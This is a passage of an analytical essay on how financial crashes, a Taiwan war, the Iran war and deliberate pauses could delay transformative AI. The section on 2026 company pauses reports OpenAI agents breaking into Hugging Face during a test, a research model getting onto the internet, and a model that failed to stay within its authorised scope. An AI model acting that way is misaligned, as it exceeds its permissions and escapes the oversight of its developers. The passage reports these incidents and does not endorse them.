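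The boom also left useful infrastructure behind. Telecommunications companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and when they went bankrupt, new owners bought it cheaply. Global Crossing spent well over $10 billion on its network, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5 per cent of the business for $250 million. This cheap capacity helped later internet companies. AI chips become outdated faster than cable. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, a five-year-old chip does less than a fifth of the work of a new one for the same money. Buildings and grid connections last much longer.

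Erdil draws a more pessimistic lesson from the internet industry, whose revenue growth rate fell about tenfold after the 1990s. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled only once a decade, it would take more than 70 years to reach the $20 trillion that Erdil associates with automating remote work.

However, the crash can't have caused all of that slowdown. An industry that doubles every year soon runs out of new customers, so the internet's growth rate would have fallen sharply even without the crash. The internet's usefulness also grew much faster than its revenue, as people found more to do online and paid little or nothing for most of it. The precedent is good evidence that a boom can give way to decades of slower revenue growth, but much weaker evidence that technical progress stops.

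### A scenario with a depression

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, an online essay from 2025, describes a future in which economic and political trouble prevents superhuman AI from arriving this decade. It keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. Its author didn't think this future was the most likely one, and wrote the essay to show that the *AI 2027* scenario wasn't inevitable.

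In the story, a trade war in 2025 brings down share prices and grows into a second Great Depression. A fictional American company called OpenBrain loses a deal for billions of dollars' worth of data centres, and many smaller AI companies collapse, but OpenBrain still quadruples its computing power that year. America loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips in early 2026, and late that year China invades Taiwan. Engineers at TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer of advanced chips, destroy their own factory, and the replacements will take more than four years to build. By the end of 2027, computing power has stopped growing, better methods are bringing smaller gains, and AI is entering a long period of slow progress.

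| Step in the scenario | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The trade war escalates | In part. The United States proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners in November |
| Depression | No. The country lost jobs in November, but unemployment was 4 per cent |
| Money for AI dries up in 2025 | No. Capital spending set a record in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Computing power becomes very expensive | Prices rose, but alongside booming demand |
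| Many AI companies collapse | No. Lenders do now treat some neoclouds as very risky |
| Taiwan's chips are lost | No. Nvidia's sales are at a record |

The employment figures come from The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The scenario differs most from reality in the price of computing power, which soars in the story as AI companies fail. Todd found that rental prices rose by 30 per cent in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30 per cent annually. One possible reason for the rise was demand for AI coding tools.

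The trade war was the scenario's first step, but it didn't lead to the rest by itself. It may have contributed to the trouble in November, when news of the tariffs arrived during the sell-off. But a scenario whose steps must happen in order becomes less likely with each added step. If each of five steps has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five happening is about 3 per cent.

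The scenario is also a weak example of a long delay. In early 2027 its AI is already slightly better than people at most tasks on a desktop computer, and the best Chinese system triples the speed of research. That is close to automating all remote work, which many real-world forecasters don't expect until the 2030s. The stall comes after that point, so even a depression followed by a war delays AI by only years. The essay expects the chip shortage to last about half a decade.

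AI could stall without a war or depression, according to a reader's comment below the essay. The commenter argued that a single system for training models would cost around $100 billion by 2027. If AI agents weren't reliable by then, companies would have no reason to pay for anything larger, and computing power would grow only as fast as chips improve. AI hasn't stalled this way so far, because agents have become useful enough for Anthropic's quarterly revenue to grow 47 per cent between the second and third quarters. But OpenAI's flat income in the autumn shows how quickly one disappointing model can affect a company's finances.

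### What would survive a crash

Chips that are already installed would keep running. Most of their cost is the purchase price, which the owner has already paid, so it makes sense to keep using them as long as they earn more than their electricity and upkeep cost. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its creditors would take over the chips and try to rent them out. A crash could even make experiments cheaper for labs that still had money.

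The leading labs do have money. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion within a year. Todd puts the rental price of an H100 at about $2 an hour, so that sum would rent about 4 million of them for the whole year. Anthropic was using perhaps 2.2 million in July. The comparison is rough, because the commitments also include equipment and leases that will last for years, but it suggests that Anthropic's computing power could keep growing for a while even if it ordered nothing more.

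Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could also cut their AI spending sharply without failing. They have large businesses that don't depend on AI, and they could buy data centres from bankrupt rivals. Their shareholders might not let them buy, though. Alphabet's shares fell by 12 or 13 per cent after it reported its third-quarter spending, and in a panic investors would reward the companies that stopped building.

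The weakness in this reply is that the same few companies are one another's customers, suppliers and owners. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Microsoft and Alphabet put $26 billion into Anthropic when it listed, and Anthropic will spend much of its money on chips and data centres from companies like these. Oracle and Nvidia rely on OpenAI as a major customer. If OpenAI couldn't pay, its suppliers would lose revenue just when their cash was needed.

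Governments might also step in. The American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and officials who see AI as a contest with China would have a reason to rescue an important lab or buy its data centres. Public money might come with conditions that slow research, such as reserving chips for the military. Voters who want fewer data centres may not want to pay to rescue the companies that own them. Governments are therefore more likely to help one or two companies than the whole industry, but that might be enough to keep the leading research going.

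### How a crash could cost decades

A crash would delay transformative AI by decades only if the computing power that companies have already bought or begun to build falls well short of what transformative AI requires. If the existing chips are nearly enough, better methods will close the gap even while spending is low.

A crash would delay AI for long only if spending also stayed low. Chip sales recovered within four years of the dot-com peak, and a similar recovery would leave AI only a year or two behind. For a longer slump, AI would have to earn too little to attract investors even after prices had fallen and the most indebted companies had gone. The slump would also have to include China, where companies and the government could otherwise keep spending while American investors stayed away.

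A long delay would also require progress in methods to slow. With spending flat, improvements in chips alone would take about seven years to increase computing power tenfold. If better methods also tripled how much each chip could accomplish every year, effective compute would increase tenfold in about 19 months. A long delay is therefore hard to reconcile with the belief that AI already does much of the work of AI research, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments soon limits that work.

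These conditions are more likely to hold together than separately, because they all hold if today's AI is much further from transformative AI than its investors believe. In that case, AI would disappoint customers, and investors would have good reason to stay away. But transformative AI would then take a long time even without a crash, so the crash would explain only part of the wait. A crash caused by high interest rates or one company's bad debts would be much weaker evidence about what AI can do, and investors would probably return once credit became cheaper.

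## What a major war would do

A war over Taiwan could close or destroy the factories that make nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips, whereas a financial crash would leave them able to fill new orders when credit returned. Replacing their output would probably take four years or more, and until then researchers would have to rely mostly on chips they already had. The delay would last decades only if the war also ruined the countries that would build the replacement factories.

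### What Taiwan makes

A finished AI chip is several chips in one package. A logic chip does the calculations, and stacks of memory chips beside it supply the data. Nvidia designs logic chips but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and then joins the logic and memory chips, a step called advanced packaging.

In *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation from February 2026, Mickle puts Taiwan's share of the world's high-end chips at 90 per cent. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said 97 per cent the month before, which Mickle considers slightly too high. The often-quoted 92 per cent describes factories in 2019. Roughly a tenth of the supply therefore comes from elsewhere, mainly from Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plant in Arizona. The share made elsewhere is smaller for the newest chips. Live in the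 Future, a technology site, cites industry estimates that TSMC has about 95 per cent of the market for 3-nanometre chips.

Other countries supply much of what goes into the package. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes South Korea as central to memory chips and Japan as a leading source of silicon wafers, chemicals and manufacturing equipment. A war confined to Taiwan would leave those industries in place.

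The Arizona plant began making chips for Nvidia in 2025, but it still sends them to Taiwan for packaging. The United States has under 3 per cent of the world's capacity for assembling, testing and packaging chips, according to *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. ITIF expects the country to make nearly 30 per cent of the most advanced chips by 2032 if companies build everything they have announced. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030 (*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, 2025).

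### How long replacement would take

To switch from TSMC to another manufacturer, Nvidia would have to adapt each chip design to the new factory's process. The factory would then need time to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. The few other advanced factories would have little spare capacity, and Nvidia would have to bid for it against Apple and every other TSMC customer. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) predicts that the move would take years for these reasons.

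*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on how a conflict would affect AI, repeats two much more precise figures. The first is that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The essay links to a report for this but doesn't name the report or explain the assumptions behind the figure. The second is that world processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. This figure comes from a 2022 newsletter article, which gave no calculation for it.

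Neither figure is a good estimate of how long AI companies would be short of chips. Samsung and Intel are probably only a generation or two behind TSMC, so twenty months might be enough for one of them to make chips as good as TSMC's, but making as many would take longer. The 15-year figure looks too high. Taiwan makes only about 18 per cent of the world's semiconductors of all kinds, so global output could fall that far only if factories elsewhere also stopped for lack of Taiwanese parts and expertise.

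Epoch AI's estimated lead time of four to five years for a new advanced chip factory is a better guide to how long it would take to replace the lost output. Supplies would start to recover sooner because some factories are already under construction. But the estimate assumes that equipment makers are working normally and that TSMC's engineers are free to help, and a war could prevent both.

The wider economy would suffer at the same time. According to Mickle, a confidential McKinsey report commissioned in 2022 by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 per cent and Chinese output by 16 per cent. It also estimated that many large technology companies had enough chips to last several months. Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a conflict at more than $10 trillion, or about 8 per cent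 of today's world output. ITIF (2025) cites a US International Trade Commission working paper (Jones et al., 2023), which found that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59 per cent. AI companies could afford that increase, but hardly anybody would have the newest chips to sell, and investors would be running short of money.

### Blockade, capture and destruction

A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging any factories, because the island imports nearly all its fuel. Benzinga's *Intel's Most Overlooked Edge Over TSMC* reports a warning from Pat Gelsinger that Taiwan holds less than three weeks of energy reserves. Gelsinger is a former chief executive of Intel, TSMC's rival, and has an interest in stressing TSMC's weaknesses. Once shipping resumed, the factories could restart within months.

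China might use a blockade to bargain for the chips. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, Chinese military exercises cut TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Investors backed by Chinese state credit then offer to buy 51 per cent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect Taiwan's trade if TSMC and the government accept. The United States would have to decide whether to fire first. If the deal went through, production would resume, but China would have a say in who got the chips.

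An invasion that captured Taiwan's chip factories intact might still not yield any chips. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason considered how Taiwan might keep the factories out of Chinese hands. They thought Taiwan was unlikely to blow up its most valuable industry, and found quiet sabotage more credible. An engineer could contaminate the optics of a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, or spoil the patterned plates it prints from. Engineers might do this whatever their government decided. The most advanced machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and need constant attention, so a captured factory would also depend on foreign suppliers who had probably left.

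Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, points out that China could destroy TSMC with missiles, without invading Taiwan. It argues that this would become China's best strategy if AI were about to give the United States an unassailable military advantage. It therefore favors letting China buy chips from TSMC, so that China too would lose by attacking the company.

### Research without new chips

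The table extends the earlier projection of the world's AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, assuming that a war begins in January 2028 and that no chips wear out. In one scenario, a blockade stops all production for six months, and the factories then return to their original schedule. In the other, bombing destroys Taiwan's factories, and for four years the rest of the world adds only a tenth of the computing power that the whole world would have added without the war.

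| End of year | No war | Six-month blockade | Factories destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 144 million | 144 million | 144 million |
| 2028 | 245 million | 194 million | 154 million |
| 2029 | 416 million | 366 million | 171 million |
| 2030 | 708 million | 657 million | 200 million |
| 2031 | 1,203 million | 1,152 million | 250 million |

The blockade would leave the world about five months behind at the end of 2028, and the gap would then shrink. Losing the factories would set it back about three years, because without a war the stock would have reached 250 million around the start of 2029. Even so, the world would have five times as much AI computing power in 2031 as at the end of 2026.

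A leading lab's computing power could grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips if the lab got a larger share of them. In mid-2026, Anthropic was using perhaps 2.2 million of the world's roughly 28 million H100-equivalents, or about 8 per cent. A government that treated AI as a weapon could order cloud companies to hand over their chips, which might give a lab several times as much computing power even if no one made new chips.

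Researchers would also keep improving their methods, though the pace would depend on who does the research. If research effort grew fast enough for methods to improve threefold a year, they would be 81 times as efficient after four years. If the chip shortage stopped research effort from growing, they would be only about 5.4 times as efficient, according to the AI Futures Project's equation with β set at 1.

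AI systems that do AI research could supply the missing growth, since better methods would let the same chips do more research. At a β of 1, that is just enough to maintain the threefold pace. A war after AI had taken over AI research might therefore delay progress much less than one in 2027. Erdil's doubts about software progress without larger experiments would still apply.

### Which country would fall behind

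Export controls already keep most of TSMC's best chips out of China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that an invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's AI much more than China's and could give China a decisive lead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports a similar result from a role-playing exercise about AI competition, in which Western companies fell back significantly when China seized TSMC's factories. In about a third of the exercise's most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan.

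The essay on Taiwan war timelines reaches a less certain conclusion. China also gets some of its computing power from chips made in Taiwan, and in a war it would lose access to American suppliers and smuggled chips. The United States would still have the Arizona plant, Intel and a larger stock of installed chips.

A hypothetical example shows how long that stock might protect the American lead. If the United States had five times as much computing power as China and then stopped adding any, while China's own factories raised its total by 50 per cent a year, China would catch up after four years. Building new advanced factories elsewhere would take about as long. The result depends mostly on how fast Chinese production grows, and that production would be a target in a long war.

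### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. The two sides agreed a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, but shipping had not meaningfully resumed when Epoch AI published *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) two days later. The paper examined what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months.

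Energy was the most obvious danger. The closure cut off about 20 per cent of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 per cent. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate 30 to 40 per cent of their electricity from gas. But TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3 per cent of its revenue, and its operating profit was more than half of revenue. Epoch AI calculated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip production. It also expected Taiwan to ration other businesses' electricity before TSMC's.

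Chip factories also use helium, and the Gulf supplies about a third of the world's. As with energy, Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers, such as the operators of hospital scanners, but its analyst was less confident about helium.

Data centres were more exposed. Those already running would stay open, because electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year and the chip rents for more than $15,000. Higher energy prices could still stop some planned projects in Europe and Asia. American projects were largely safe, because the United States produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't bid up the domestic price.

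In the Gulf, Iranian attacks had hit Amazon and Oracle data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI that may eventually need five gigawatts. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than a tenth of the world's AI data centres. It thought the loss of Gulf investment might matter most. That investment came to tens of billions of dollars a year, while the industry's annual spending was approaching $1 trillion.

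Epoch AI concluded that even a long closure probably wouldn't derail the build-out unless the war escalated dramatically. Companies kept building, and their capital spending set a record in the third quarter of 2026. That fits the forecast, but fully tests it only if shipping stayed disrupted for as long as Epoch AI had assumed. An energy shock can also do harm later by raising inflation and interest rates, and high interest rates were among investors' main worries in the November sell-off.

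AI development withstood the war because its supplies became scarcer and more expensive but could still be bought, and AI companies can outbid almost anyone. In a war over Taiwan, chip factories could be bombed and gas shipments blockaded, and AI companies couldn't get those supplies at any price.

### Could a war speed AI up?

The Second World War sped up the research that governments expected to help them win. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than three years after its army took charge of the project. In mid-1942, American laboratories had enough penicillin to treat about ten patients. Two years later, companies had made 2.3 million doses for the Normandy landings. The US Army also paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables.

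Work that seemed less useful to the war stopped. The BBC closed its television service in September 1939 and didn't reopen it until June 1946. American carmakers built almost no civilian cars for more than three years. In Germany, the engineer Konrad Zuse had a working programmable computer by 1941, but the government refused to fund an electronic version because it didn't consider the work important to the war. Allied bombing destroyed the original machine in 1943.

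Governments would probably favour AI today, since armies already use it. They could override planning rules, give data centres priority for electricity and make rival labs share chips and discoveries. Extra money would matter less than it did in the 1940s, because AI spending is already high. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year, while four companies' AI spending in 2026 equals more than 2 per cent. Industrial capacity would be the main constraint, as it was with the bomb. American plants were out of the enemy's reach in the 1940s, but many of the plants most important to AI are in Taiwan, where they could be attacked.

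America's wartime production of synthetic rubber is a more hopeful precedent. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90 per cent of America's natural rubber. The country had barely begun to make synthetic rubber for tyres, but by 1945 it was making more than 800,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year. A government determined to replace Taiwan's chips might likewise need less than the usual four to five years. But chip factories are harder to copy. American companies already knew the basic chemistry of synthetic rubber, whereas TSMC's factories depend heavily on its engineers' unwritten know-how.

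Forecasters have given little attention to how a major war would affect AI timelines. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* stood at 18 per cent in December 2025. The market is explicitly about whether a boost from military research would outweigh the loss of chips. It is tiny, so the figure is little more than the opinion of a few interested people, who expected the loss of chips to matter more. One of them argued that the war would probably be too short for military research to make up for the chip shortage.

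War could also slow AI through sabotage. If leaders came to see AI as decisive during the fighting, they would spend more on it, but the essay on Taiwan war timelines suggests they might also start secret national projects and attack each other's chip factories and data centres.

### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

Official warnings about Taiwan have centred on 2027. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that the threat to the island would materialise within six years. In July 2023, Mickle reports, the heads of the CIA and of American national intelligence told four technology executives that China's military spending could mean it would move on Taiwan in 2027. President Xi Jinping has ordered China's forces to be ready by then, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, but that doesn't mean he has decided to attack. Many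 defence planners doubt that China could move so soon.

Manifold's play-money market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* gave a 35 per cent chance on 19 April 2026, up from 32 per cent on 8 March. That is about 11 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Such markets are rough guides to distant events, because traders gain little by correcting a price when the market may take years to resolve. The figure may also leave out blockades, which are easier to start and call off than an invasion.

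If a war destroyed the factories and delayed AI by three years, a 35 per cent chance of such a war would make the average forecast date about one year later. The true adjustment is smaller, because some invasions would leave the factories usable and some would come after the milestone. The adjustment could still matter more for the shortest timelines than for the others. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Chinese leaders would have more reason to act if they thought the United States was about to make a breakthrough in AI. If so, war becomes more likely when AI is advancing fastest, and forecasters can't treat the two as independent.

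### A war that destroys industry

If Taiwan were lost, Samsung, Intel, ASML and Japan's suppliers would be left to rebuild the industry. If the fighting spread across East Asia, South Korean memory production and Japanese chemical supplies could be lost too. Destroying ASML or its suppliers in Europe would prevent other countries from equipping new advanced factories. Each further loss would slow recovery, because every stage of chipmaking needs products from the others.

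Even then, judging by history, a ruined industrial economy can recover within about a decade. West Germany and Japan had both regained their pre-war output by the mid-1950s. But both received aid and could buy machinery from the United States, which the war had left undamaged. A nuclear war between the United States and China might leave no country able to provide such help, and it could kill many of the people who know how to make chips.

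Suppose such a war destroyed 99 per cent of the world's AI chips. If the remaining stock grew 1.7-fold a year, regaining the old level would take nearly nine years. Survivors would first have to restore power, trade and the chip industry, and if that took ten years, the total delay would be nearly 19 years. If the stock then grew only 1.4-fold a year, the total delay would be about 24 years.

Some of what AI companies have learned would survive in published papers and copies of finished models, so researchers wouldn't have to start over. But they would need hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and a society still rebuilding homes and hospitals might not be able to afford them for a generation. In that case, transformative AI would be decades away, even if researchers in 2026 had been within a few years of it.

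## A deliberate slowdown

A crash takes away the money for new chips, and a war can take away the factories that make them. If companies or governments choose to slow AI down, the chips, the factories and the researchers' knowledge remain. Progress can resume soon after they change their minds, so the length of the delay depends on how long they maintain the slowdown and how much AI development it covers.

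If a government banned large training runs for two years but let companies keep buying chips and improving their methods, a company could start after the ban on roughly the model it would have been training by then anyway. It would lose only the time that run takes and whatever it would have learned from the models it skipped. If the ban also covered chips and research, the company would restart where it left off, two years late. A pause can also come too soon, according to felipecalerof in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* If it ends before the most dangerous stage of development begins, it may not add any time to that stage and might even shorten it.

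### What companies stopped in 2026

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the training the company paused in August, and Anthropic described its pauses in a post late that month. In September one of OpenAI's research models got onto the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, set teams of agents to look for other ways out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

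| Announced or reported | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | two weeks |
| August, OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | until 28 August |
| August, Anthropic | its riskier training environments | several weeks |
| September, OpenAI | training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | less than two weeks |
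| September, OpenAI | the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | shelved, but GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December |
| November, Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, to January |
| November, Anthropic | general release of new frontier models | until it gets better at detecting misuse |

Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision kept that model from the public but didn't stop work on the next one.

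Anthropic's November pretraining delay is different because no incident prompted it. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would use the time to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei concedes will make up for part of the delay.

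Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures model to estimate that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Outsiders also can't check the delay. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. Even this sceptical account accepts that something was delayed, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for the stock-market listing, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. But Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

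### How much delay the proposals seek

In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter, which doesn't propose a particular delay.

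In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies spent it on alignment. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He said that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

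His November sequel proposed a law that would bar a new model much more capable than its predecessors from helping to develop later ones for its first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily, with an exemption for safety work. Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no values for those thresholds. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

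Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project went much further after METR's report on Anthropic, calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecasts don't allow for either. The group had already described such an agreement in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, proposes the longest delay. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would last until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades".

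| Proposal | Delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, for every new model | about 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to top-expert-dominating AI |
| 60- to 90-day wait by law | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Amodei's September essay | a year or two before critical capabilities |
| *AI 2040* | ten years before superintelligence |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | potentially decades before superintelligence |

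The first two rows are Lifland's median estimates, which he calls highly uncertain. The estimates for the legal wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delay is longer for later milestones because each generation of models adds another wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström still finds 14 days hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations separate self-improving AI from the most dangerous systems, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

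A stricter domestic law could do more. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and at least 25 per cent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving their models. Alternatively, the law could bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. The group expects the limits on computing power to slow progress most in the early stages, and the nine-month rule to matter more later, when AI is doing more of the research.

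### The case against slowing down

President Trump said in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. His administration's 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, treats global dominance in AI as the goal and regulation as an obstacle to it. In June 2025, more than a year before the current proposals, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Huang argued that the way to make AI safe is to develop it in the open, where more people can examine it.

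Some opponents distrust the regulators. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei wants officials to hold a kill switch over AI but doesn't explain who would keep those officials in line. Le Pogam also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from competition. Delay also harms people. IFP, a Washington think tank that favours preparing for a slowdown, lists faster economic growth and cures for diseases among the benefits a slowdown could postpone.

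In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Amodei's answer would show whether the disagreement is about China, and so whether a treaty with China would address his objections.

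The argument about China depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. They would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped completely, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Even if having no new models to copy doubled that time, the United States couldn't stop on its own for decades without losing its lead.

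### What a slowdown of decades would require

A lasting slowdown therefore needs the participation of China, and eventually of everyone else who could build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues expect that an agreement between the United States and China, without worldwide enforcement, would last perhaps a couple of years before another country catches up. China's interest is uncertain. It is behind and might welcome an enforced agreement that stops either country from winning, but it has dismissed the American calls to slow down as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

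Neither side would trust the other, so each would need to check how the other was using its chips. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. Inspectors would count new chips as they left the factory, which is feasible because few factories make them.

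Finding the existing chips is harder. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of them, and that equipment to monitor their use would take one or two years to prepare. The world is projected to have the equivalent of 48 million H100s at the end of 2026. If countries hid the other 1.5 per cent, they would have 720,000 between them, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Any one country would have far fewer, and the group calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

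Limits on chips get weaker as methods improve. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train with today's methods, 10,000 times the treaty's limit. At that rate, training it would fall within the limit in about nine and a half years. If restrictions slowed research on methods to a quarter of that pace, it would take nearly 38 years. A slowdown of decades therefore has to restrict research as well, which is much harder to police because people can share new methods by email. Scher and colleagues propose legal bans on certain research, backed by interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

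Political support would have to last just as long. An agreement that began in 2027 and ran for twenty years would have to survive five American presidential elections. If it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving all five. At 80 per cent per election, that falls to 33 per cent. The record of arms control is only somewhat encouraging. Two successive treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the second in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president.

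These risks are why *AI 2040* aims for ten years. In that scenario the two countries let AI improve under supervision, pause in the mid-2030s when it matches the best human minds, and use it to work on alignment. By then economic growth has reached double and even triple digits, so transformative AI in the full sense has already arrived, and the agreement delays what comes after it. Delaying transformative AI itself for decades would require something closer to the draft treaty, which aims to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

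### Nuclear power after the 1970s

Nuclear power stalled in the United States for decades without a treaty. American electricity companies cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. The next reactors to be ordered and completed, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024. The cancellations began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity slowed and building costs and interest rates rose. The accident then brought stricter rules and stronger public opposition.

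AI could stall as nuclear power did if credit were expensive, voters hostile and regulators cautious at the same time. A stall can also become hard to reverse. American companies lost much of their experience of building reactors, and the new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Even so, American nuclear output roughly tripled between 1979 and 2000, because companies finished many reactors already under construction and ran them for more of the year.

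The comparison with nuclear power fails in other ways. Electricity companies could burn coal and gas instead, whereas an employer who wants cheap expert work has no obvious substitute for AI. Reactors became more expensive to build, while AI at any given level of ability is getting cheaper. Nuclear power also didn't stall everywhere. France was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from it by 1990, and China now builds more reactors than any other country. The United States could fall behind in reactors without much danger, but its leaders think falling behind in AI would be dangerous.

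### Local limits on data centres

Local opposition can slow AI without any national decision. Texas, one of the main places companies build data centres, has paused approvals for connecting them to its grid. Such a pause leaves existing sites running, and developers can build in another state or generate their own power, though either may take longer or cost more.

Ireland shows how gradual the effect can be. From early 2022 its grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. Data centres' share of the country's electricity still rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, as sites that already had connections used more of the power they had contracted for.

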